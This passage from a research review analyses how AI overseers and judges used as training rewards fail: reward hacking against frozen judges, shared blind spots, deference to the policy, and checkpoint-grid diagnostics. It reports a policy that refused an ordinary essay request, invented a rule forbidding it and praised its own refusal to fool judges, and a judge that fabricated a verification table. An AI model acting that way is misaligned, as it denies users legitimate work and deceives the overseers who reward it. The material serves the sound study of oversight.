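For the many tasks that have no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a more powerful judge out of training and using its verdicts as a proxy for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and their results show how it can fail.

The team used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge to score responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then froze these judges and used them to reward policies on separate prompts. Finally, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

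Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained against them earned almost the maximum reward, but the gold-standard judge eventually gave these policies lower scores, revealing the reward hacking. Other judges reasoned before giving a score, and had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When policies were trained against the larger of these, their scores rose under both the training judge and the gold-standard judge, so the training appeared to have succeeded.

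When the researchers read the responses from one of the most successful policies, they found that it had learned to deceive both judges. In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits for success. The policy refused, invented a rule prohibiting such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so responses they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy scored 89.6% for creative writing and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

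Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which judge would train better policies. One of the judges that scored directly, with a rubric to help it, had an agreement of 89.7 with the gold-standard judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 85.9 for the smaller reasoning judge. Yet the gold-standard judge's scores fell for policies trained against the judge with the rubric and rose for those trained against the reasoning judge.

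A stronger judge can show that something has gone wrong. If the overseer's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, someone needs to read the responses to find out whether the policy is improving. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to exploit a weakness that the overseer and the judge share.

If the overseer and the stronger judge share a weakness, their agreement can hide the overseer's errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and 100 of the 200 wrong ones use a trick that fools both judges. Both accept the 800 correct answers and the 100 that use the trick, and reject the other 100. The overseer's J is then 1 when the stronger judge supplies the labels, but its true J is 0.50. If training leads the policy to use the trick in all 200 wrong answers, the true J falls to zero while the two judges still agree on every answer.

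Training the overseer on the gold-standard judge's verdicts makes the two more likely to share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against these judges fooled them but not the gold-standard judge. One possible explanation is that copying the gold-standard judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, though Liu and colleagues interpret the result as showing that access to this reasoning made the smaller judges more effective. By the standard for hidden labels, the gold-standard verdicts on the held-out prompts were new, but the judge that gave them had already influenced the overseer.

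Two strong judges from different companies can agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether AI agents had taken improper shortcuts. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched only 19 of 25 clear human labels. Where they agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. The sample was too small and targeted to give a reliable error rate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a stronger judge isn't necessarily a more independent one.

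A better stand-in would come from a different model family and have played no part in training the overseer. People would still need to read a random sample of the current policy's answers, including some that both the stand-in and the overseer accept, because comparing their verdicts can't reveal a mistake they share.

### When only the easy tasks have labels

Even perfectly accurate hidden labels can be unrepresentative, because they usually cover tasks with a definite answer, such as competition mathematics, while the overseer may also be rewarding essays or research plans. Fiedler tested two frozen judges on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. The table gives J for mathematics and biology.

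| Judge | Model that answered | J, mathematics | J, biology |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 |

For each judge and each model, J was lower in biology than in mathematics. Mistral Large's J of 0.09 was not clearly different from zero. Someone with labels only for mathematics would have overestimated how well these judges assessed the same models' biology answers. Both subjects have definite answers, so the difference could be larger for tasks that don't.

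The uncertainty grows with the share of wrong answers that have no labels. Suppose 40% of a policy's wrong answers are on tasks with hidden labels, and the overseer accepts 10% of those answers. The overall false-acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 0.04, if the overseer rejects every other wrong answer, to 0.64, if it accepts them all.

Co-training could widen the gap between labelled and unlabelled tasks. Developers would probably train the overseer on labels from the same easily checked tasks, so it might learn to check answers there and defer to the policy everywhere else. This is an inference, since the judges in Fiedler's tests were frozen, but hidden labels from the easy tasks could not rule it out. To find out, developers would have to randomly sample all the tasks in the run, pay experts to label the answers that no program can check, and report J separately for each kind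 of task.

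## Is the overseer checking the evidence or deferring to the policy?

An overseer that accepts a wrong answer may have checked it badly, or may have trusted the policy and barely checked. J can be the same in both cases. An experimenter can tell them apart by keeping the answer fixed and separately varying the evidence for it and the overseer's belief about where the answer came from.

### Varying the evidence and the source

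Suppose the policy has to work out whether a tenant may end a lease early. It answers yes and cites clause 14. The experimenter makes three versions of the lease:

- Intact: clause 14 lets the tenant leave with two months' notice.
- Removed: the lease has no clause about leaving early.
- Contradicted: clause 14 forbids leaving early.

The policy's response is word for word the same for all three versions of the lease. It is correct when the lease is intact, unsupported when the clause is missing, and wrong when the clause forbids leaving.

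The experimenter also tells the overseer that the response came either from the policy or from a weak source, such as a small model with a poor record. That makes six combinations, which the experimenter assigns at random to lease questions. The leases should be invented, and the overseer's settings should match those used in training, as with planted answers.

Here are some made-up acceptance rates for the intact and contradicted leases.

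| Stated source | Evidence intact | Evidence contradicted | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Weak source | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each difference is a J, because the answer is correct with the intact lease and wrong with the contradicted one. This overseer can read a lease, since contradicting the clause halves its acceptance of the weak source's answers. But when an answer appears to come from the policy, the overseer's verdict depends little on the evidence, and a wrong answer earns only 0.10 less than a correct one, out of a possible reward of 1. An overseer that was bad at reading leases would show a small difference in both rows.

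The leases with the clause removed can also reveal whether the overseer accepts anything it can't refute. Such an overseer would reject the contradicted answer but accept the unsupported one.

### What the interaction term means

The matching logistic regression predicts the log-odds of acceptance, where p is the probability that the overseer accepts:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × intact + b₂ × policy + b₃ × intact × policy

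"Intact" is 1 for the intact lease and 0 for the contradicted one, and "policy" is 1 when the experimenter names the policy as the source. The rates above give b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 1.79, b₂ = 2.14 and b₃ = −0.58. Intact evidence multiplies the odds of acceptance by 6 (e^1.79) for the weak source but by only 3.4 for the policy. The interaction term, b₃, is the difference between those two effects in log-odds. A negative value means that evidence affects acceptance less when the policy is named as the source.

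The overseer could fail to constrain the policy even if the interaction were zero. By Bayes' rule, a source's record and a piece of independent evidence add in log-odds. An overseer that weighed evidence equally for both sources, but trusted the policy more from the start, could accept 97% of the policy's answers with intact evidence and 85% with contradicted evidence. The interaction would then be zero, but J, the difference in acceptance rates, would fall from 0.40 for the weak source to 0.12 for the policy. The experimenter should report both, because the interaction helps to show why the verdict depends less on the evidence, and J shows how much acceptance the policy loses by being wrong.

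Detecting the drop in J from 0.40 to 0.10 with 80% power takes about 50 responses for each of the four combinations, while detecting the interaction of −0.58 takes about 900, mainly because acceptance rates near 1 give imprecise estimates of log-odds. Including the third version of the lease adds one evidence term and one interaction to the regression.

Naming the source may not work well as a test of a co-trained overseer. In ordinary training, every answer comes from the policy and none is labeled with its author. An overseer that has learned to defer may be responding to the policy's style, so a "weak source" label might have no effect. The experimenter could have another model rewrite the response in a different style, then check that the facts are unchanged. If the overseer has come to accept every answer from any source, both differences will be small, but they would also be small if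 it couldn't understand the lease. Asking it directly what clause 14 allows would help distinguish the two cases.

### What labels do to frozen judges

Two recent experiments changed the stated source of an answer but not the evidence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six frozen judges choose between pairs of answers to factual questions and between pairs of short stories. They added a sentence saying who had written each one, then swapped the two sentences. When the labels were "human" and "large language model", the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 6 percentage points on the factual questions and 16 on the stories. For Gemma-3-27B, the change on the stories was 45 points. When each label was paired with "unknown source" on the factual questions, "expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points and "human" by 7.

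*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five frozen judges, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on two paraphrases of the same summary, so there was little real difference to judge. It compared true labels with no labels, false labels and a "placebo" badge that sounded credible but carried no information. Adding a placebo to the lease experiment would be useful, because any extra sentence might change a verdict.

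In one test, the judges chose between the summaries under false labels and then learned the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22%. That is a large improvement, but Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not test judges who reconsidered without seeing new labels. The judges that wrote notes also declared far more ties.

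These results show only that a label can change a verdict when the judge is choosing between two texts of similar or debatable quality. A judge might use the author's name to break ties and still reject a clear error, whoever made it. Testing this requires varying the evidence as well as the label, as in the lease experiment.

### Making the overseer answer first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou tested a way to make an overseer depend less on the answer it is judging. Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and judged them without an answer key. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones.

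Zhou switched off the policy's extended reasoning and made it reply in a fixed format, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Over three runs on all 1,319 test problems, acceptance rose from 0.72 to an average of 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. J fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the run for which Zhou gives detailed rates. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key, as a control, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

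Zhou does not make clear whether the updated model or the original one gave the verdicts behind the headline figures. If the updated model did, the overseer was co-trained in the sense that its weights changed, but it was not rewarded for judging well. A further test used a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers on 128 test problems before training and 89% afterwards. The policy's new answers were therefore enough to produce most of the rise without any change in the judge.

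Zhou then tried two prompts on the trained policy's answers to those 128 problems, again identifying the judge only as Qwen3-4B. One prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain. With this prompt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The other, the commit-first prompt, left the policy's answer in view but made the judge write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing the two answers, and allowed it to accept only if they matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, or roughly one of them, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time.

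Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that seeing the policy's answer pulls the judge towards it. Anchoring probably explains much of the difference, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Under commit-first, a simple match decided the verdict, whereas the ordinary judge gave a score. The ordinary judge's instructions also put the score before the explanation and limited the whole reply to 256 tokens, so the judge may have had little room to solve anything before scoring. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same room to work and apply the same matching rule.

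Zhou also used this idea as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned reward when their answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and J stayed between 0.91 and 0.95. With J this high, the policy earned no reward for convincing mistakes, but its accuracy still barely changed in two short rounds of training.

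When Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the ordinary judge, acceptance of wrong answers rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two, so a single run without a rise would be weak evidence that a setup is safe. Zhou repeated three of these runs with a separate judge, Qwen3-4B, which solved the problems itself without seeing the policy's answers. It accepted only about 0.5% of the wrong answers in each run.

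Commit-first judging requires an overseer that can solve the problem itself. In a programming test without any training, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the programs' true success rate. Committing to a solution first cut this excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

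In the GSM8K experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the restricted policy solved about 20%. The overseer was in effect much stronger than the policy, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the overseer is weaker. When a weak overseer can't solve a problem, commit-first judging rejects every correct answer, so the policy gets no reward for solving it.

### A ceiling on false acceptance

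Zhou also derives a limit on how often an overseer of this kind can be fooled. Consider only the problems that the policy gets wrong. The overseer settles on its own answer without using the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. Whenever they match on one of these problems, the overseer's answer must be wrong too. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes on the same problems:

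false-acceptance rate ≤ 1 − overseer's solving accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong

If the measured rate is above the ceiling set by the overseer's own solving accuracy, the overseer did not solve the problems independently and then compare answers. Zhou compares the rate of 0.719 under the recompute prompt with a ceiling of 0.07, which is 1 minus the judge's solving accuracy of 0.93. But Zhou reports that accuracy for the tested problems in general, apparently not for the ones the policy got wrong, which could be harder.

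The error this introduces can't be very large here. If the judge fails on 7% of all problems and the policy is wrong on 70% of them, the judge's error rate on the policy's failures is at most 0.07/0.70 = 0.10. The measured 0.719 is also far above that, so Zhou's conclusion still holds. If the policy were right 95% of the time, the bound would be 0.07/0.05, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. The experimenter would then have to measure the overseer's solving accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong.

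Zhou then uses the excess over the ceiling to calculate the minimum amount of information that passed from the policy's answer into the judge's own. An excess of Δ implies at least 2Δ² nats, which is 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) for Zhou's figures. Zhou notes that this assumes the judge followed its instruction to solve the problem and compare answers. If the judge instead scored the policy's answer on how plausible it looked, it had no answer of its own for the policy's to influence.

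### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

An overseer can satisfy the bound and still be useless. Suppose a policy and an overseer have both learned from the same majority answers. Each gets 70% of problems right, and they give identical wrong answers to the rest. The overseer solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer, but it still accepts every answer, correct or wrong, so J is zero. Its solving accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong is also zero, so the ceiling is 1 and the bound holds. An experimenter who used the overall accuracy of 0.70 would set the ceiling at 0.30 and wrongly conclude that the overseer had copied the policy's answers.

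Co-training makes correlated errors more likely if both models learn from the same labels or share weights. Zhou acknowledges that strong correlation would weaken the guarantee. In the GSM8K runs, the same model made different mistakes in its two roles, largely because it had to answer without extended reasoning when acting as the policy. Without that restriction, a model that checked its own answer by solving the problem again might often repeat the mistake.

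*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers a way to detect shared mistakes, with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Both models answer the same questions separately. When each gives a single answer to multiple-choice questions with k options, the calculation is:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

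Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and observed agreement is the share of questions on which they choose the same option. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models with those accuracies would.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 four-option questions with 80% accuracy. Three possible overseers are each 70% accurate and accept the policy's answer only when it matches their own.

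| Overseer's mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | CAPA | True acceptance | False acceptance | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent of the policy's | 560 | 20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| On the same questions, with different answers | 700 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| On the same questions, mostly with the same answers | 700 | 150 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model is right or wrong. It gives 0.74 for both overseers that fail on the policy's questions, even though one rejects every wrong answer and the other accepts most of them. CAPA separates them because it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. But an overseer that is right on the same questions as the policy also scores above zero, so CAPA doesn't measure risk directly. The experimenter should report it with the share of the policy's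 wrong answers that the overseer also gives when answering independently.

In a co-trained run, a rising CAPA would be a warning that the overseer is losing its independence, even if its solving accuracy is improving. The published evidence comes from frozen judges. In the same study, nine such judges marked free-text answers by 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

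Adding judges does not necessarily help. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. Even in the run with the lowest acceptance rate, the panel accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It accepted 581 of them, compared with the roughly 497 expected if the three had judged independently. When Zhou used a panel of this kind as the training reward, the false-acceptance rate of a larger Qwen judge not used in training also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85.

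### Checking a critic or taking its word

An overseer can also defer to a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weak judge. A stronger model wrote and defended an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the defence. All the models were frozen.

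The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often that verdict was right with the share of answers deserving it that received it. The table also gives the verification rate, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts.

| Stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 with critic (points) | Verification rate without critic | Verification rate with critic |
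|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two small changes at the bottom are consistent with no effect. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points while it rejected about as many correct answers as before, so J must have risen by a similar amount. The Qwen3.5-122B pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the safer estimate.

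Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and if the judge treats its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not improve, judges tended to summarize the critic's speech as testimony instead of checking it. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at recognizing correct answers. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, we can't tell from these five pairs whether checking would have helped with such a critic.

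It is also uncertain whether the successful judges relied mainly on their own checks. Their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if they simply copied a good critic. The transcripts suggest they did not, but the verification rates cover only correct verdicts. Planting false objections would be a stronger test, because only judges that check the objections are likely to dismiss them.

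Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing in these tests. It may matter more in training, when the policy adapts to the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened, frozen judge, letting the policy reply to the critique brought validation accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

An overseer's explanation can help show what drove its verdict, but it can also mislead. In their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe two programming cases that show both.

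In one example, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The critic objected that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1 and gave a failing input. The judge worked out the limit itself and traced the case n = 3, s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. It then rejected the program, which it had accepted when judging without the critic.

In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence after writing out a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The program contained no such case and would have printed the wrong answer, 4. The judge's reply looked like careful verification, and only a comparison with the code showed that it had invented the check.

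Explanations also leave out influences known to be present. Every judge that Marioriyad and colleagues tested mentioned whether an answer was labeled as written by a person or a model at most 2% of the time, even when that label changed its choices. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

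Qwen3-235B also did the opposite, mentioning the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the factual questions, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. The judges gave a short reason after making each choice, so these results apply most directly to justifications written afterwards. An overseer that reasons at length before its verdict may reveal more, but the invented table shows that a detailed check can still be false.

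The overseer's written reasoning is useful for deciding what to test next. If the overseer writes that it accepted an answer because clause 14 allows early departure, the experimenter can change clause 14 and run the overseer again. If it relied on the clause, both its explanation and its verdict should change.

### Is deference a fault?

Deference can make an overseer more accurate while removing the penalty for mistakes, as the earlier Bayesian calculation showed. In the lease example, if 95% of the answers are correct, naming the policy instead of the weak source similarly raises the overseer's accuracy from 79% to 91% but cuts J from 0.40 to 0.10. Because of the gain in accuracy, it seems reasonable for an overseer to trust a policy that is nearly always right, just as people have good reasons to defer to doctors and engineers.

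Whether deference is a fault depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who needs one answer should take the policy's track record into account. A training reward has to distinguish between the policy's own answers, and the track record can't help with that because it is the same for all of them. The track record may also depend on the overseer. If the overseer stops penalizing wrong answers, the policy's past accuracy becomes a poor reason to expect future accuracy.

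*Confirmation bias* reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). The reanalysis suggests that many people answered when they knew and deferred to the model when they didn't. This would raise the team's score without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and would provide less and less oversight as the model improved. The pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

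In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received research suggestions from the model, so they would have done just as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

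After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so they made some use of the evidence. But when they found no contradiction, many counted that as support for the answer, a habit the lease with the missing clause would reveal. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The researchers call this confirmation bias. Some of it may have been reasonable deference by people who knew the model was usually right. The experiment can't separate bias from deference because nobody saw the same answers attributed to a less reliable source.

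A developer can use the policy's track record without building it into the reward. The overseer would be trained on the balanced mix of answers described earlier and would judge the evidence without knowing the source. Anyone who later needed the best estimate of whether a particular answer was correct could combine the overseer's verdict with the policy's track record.

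## Did the overseer get worse, or did the policy's errors get harder?

When J falls during co-training, the overseer may have become worse at judging, or the policy may have started making mistakes that are harder to catch. The fall in J looks the same in either case.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. If the overseer has become worse, the developer can return to an earlier version and fix whatever made it lenient, such as training data with almost no incorrect answers. If the policy's mistakes have become harder to catch, an earlier overseer will probably do no better, and the current one needs training on recent mistakes, longer reasoning, or help from a critic. The wrong remedy can do harm, since training a deferring overseer further on a reliable policy's ordinary answers reinforces its tendency to accept everything.

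### The checkpoint grid

To find the cause, the experimenter can test saved versions of each model against saved versions of the other:

1. Save the overseer and the policy at regular intervals, starting before training.
2. Have every saved policy answer the same problems several times. Neither model should have trained on these problems.
3. Mark each answer as correct or wrong, using hidden labels.
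4. Have every saved overseer judge every policy's answers, with the prompt, threshold and number of votes used in training.
5. Calculate J for each pair of overseer and policy.

Here is an invented grid with three checkpoints.

| | First policy | Middle policy | Last policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First overseer | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Middle overseer | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Last overseer | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

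The diagonal shows J for each policy with the overseer it faced during the run, and it falls from 0.60 to 0.42 to 0.25. Changing the overseer while keeping the answers fixed (down a column) moves J by at most 0.03. Changing the answers while keeping the overseer fixed (along a row) lowers J by more than 0.30. The last overseer judges the first policy's answers about as well as the first overseer did, so J fell along the diagonal because the policy's errors got harder to catch.

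If the last overseer had instead scored 0.10 on the first policy's answers, the overseer itself would have gotten worse, because it could no longer judge answers that the first overseer judged fairly well. The four corners of the grid are enough to recognize this and other patterns. In every row below, J falls from 0.60 to 0.25 during the run.

| What happened | First overseer, first policy | Last overseer, first policy | First overseer, last policy | Last overseer, last policy |
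|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy outran the overseer | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Overseer degraded | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Some of each | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the latest pair fails | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In the mixed case, the experimenter can divide the fall in J between the policy and the overseer by changing one model at a time. Replacing the first policy's answers with the last policy's lowers J by 0.25 under the first overseer and by 0.20 under the last, an average of 0.225. Replacing the first overseer with the last lowers J by 0.15 on the first policy's answers and by 0.10 on the last policy's, an average of 0.125. The two averages add up to the total fall of 0.35, so the change in the policy's answers accounts for nearly two-thirds of it.

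Averages would be misleading if only the last overseer paired with the last policy fails. Averaging would split the fall into 0.19 for the policy and 0.16 for the overseer, but the last overseer still judges old answers well and the first overseer still catches most new mistakes. The policy may have found a weakness that the overseer acquired during training, or the overseer may have learned to defer to answers in the current policy's style. The experimenter could test for the second by rewriting the last policy's answers in the first policy's style, keeping the mistakes. If J recovers, the overseer was probably responding to style.

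Going back to the first overseer might not work even if it has a high J on the last policy's answers. The policy learned to write for the later overseers and has had little chance to find the first one's weaknesses. It might find them quickly if it trained against that overseer again.

The grid takes less work than you might expect from its size, because the experimenter generates and labels each policy's answers only once. With ten checkpoints of each model, and 400 correct and 400 wrong answers from each policy, the overseers give 80,000 verdicts (before any repeated votes). At that sample size, a J of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.58 is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Comparisons down a column are more sensitive because the overseers judge the same answers, so the experimenter can use a paired test, as with planted answers.

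If the overseer gives scores, the experimenter should also calculate AUC in each cell. Training can shift all of an overseer's scores upwards, which lowers J at a fixed threshold even if the overseer ranks answers as well as before. In that case the developer may only need to move the threshold.

### Matching the problems

A better policy gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes come mostly from hard ones. That can lower J even if neither the overseer nor the kind of mistake has changed.

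Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong answers to easy problems and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. The first policy makes 400 mistakes, 240 on easy problems and 160 on hard ones. The last policy makes 100, of which 10 are on easy problems and 90 on hard ones.

first policy: (240 × 0.20 + 160 × 0.60) / 400 = 0.36

last policy: (10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.56

The false-acceptance rate rises by 20 points, and J falls from 0.54 to 0.34. Within each group of problems, nothing has changed.

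Zhou and colleagues dealt with this when they compared generators of different strength. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from every generator and measured rejection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each of these problems, they drew one wrong answer at random from each generator. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

The correct answers came from a separate set of problems, those that every generator had solved at least once. Subtracting one rate from the other would therefore combine results from different problems. To calculate J in a checkpoint grid, the experimenter should keep only problems on which every saved policy gave at least one correct and one wrong answer. This takes many samples, because a policy that is right 98% of the time on a problem has only a 73% chance of making at least one mistake in 64 attempts.

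Matching may matter most for overseers that reason at length. Zhou and colleagues found that as problems got harder, ordinary verifiers accepted fewer correct answers but showed no clear trend in how many wrong ones they rejected. Two reasoning verifiers got worse at both. This is partly because verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the generator's. On the harder problems, GPT-4o's own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

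A comparison on matched problems shows whether the policy's mistakes have become harder to catch on the same material, but it gives a rare slip on an easy problem as much weight as a frequent failure on a hard one. J computed on all the policy's answers better reflects what the policy currently loses by being wrong, so both measures are worth reporting.

### A grid of different models

Zhou and colleagues built a grid from 15 existing frozen models, using each as both a verifier and a generator. One row contains the drop described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong mathematical answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. The verifier and the problems were the same, so the drop must come from the answers. Nearly every other row showed a similar trend, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics. Acceptance of correct answers was already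 high and rose only slightly with stronger generators.

The team also used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing conclusions. These obvious faults became less common as the generators improved, which supports the explanation that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

A larger overseer may not be enough to fix this. GPT-4o was better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at rejecting wrong answers, but its advantage shrank as the generators got stronger. Filtering a strong generator's mathematical answers with either model raised the share that were correct by at most about 10 percentage points. Newer verifiers might keep more of their advantage.

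The columns in this grid are different models with different styles, whereas checkpoints of one policy are much more alike. Also, nobody had trained these generators to satisfy the verifiers. Applying the result to a single policy is therefore an inference, and training against the overseer could make the effect larger or change which kinds of mistakes the overseer misses.

### Frozen judges during training

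In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies against frozen judges, using the judge's score as the reward. This corresponds to the first row of a checkpoint grid. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K. Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy, with two to four runs of each. Before training, Wang set the threshold for measuring false acceptance so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

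The table shows five of the judges with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The late true-acceptance rate isn't known, so the last column gives the highest possible J, which assumes the judge had come to accept every correct answer.

| Frozen judge | AUC at start | False acceptance at start | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | J at start | Highest possible J, steps 101–150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
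| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later. The mid-sized Qwen2.5-3B went from 27% to 86%, so its J fell from about 0.53 to at most 0.14 even though its weights didn't change. A shift towards harder problems can't explain the rise. Wang tracked the Qwen judges on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training, and false acceptance rose about as much on those as on all the problems.

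The policies did this without becoming better at mathematics. On 200 held-out problems, no pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Most of the accepted mistakes that Wang inspected were fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. In one, the larger policy added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer. A policy can therefore escape an overseer's constraint by learning which mistakes the overseer tends to miss, even if those mistakes are simple.

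Wang also had to correct the labels. The first labelling program required a particular marker before the final answer, and some policies stopped writing it, so the program counted correct answers as wrong. Of 300 accepted answers that a more flexible program labelled wrong, 17 were still correct. In a checkpoint grid, a change in format like this could make an overseer seem more lenient than it is.

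### What the answer-key runs showed

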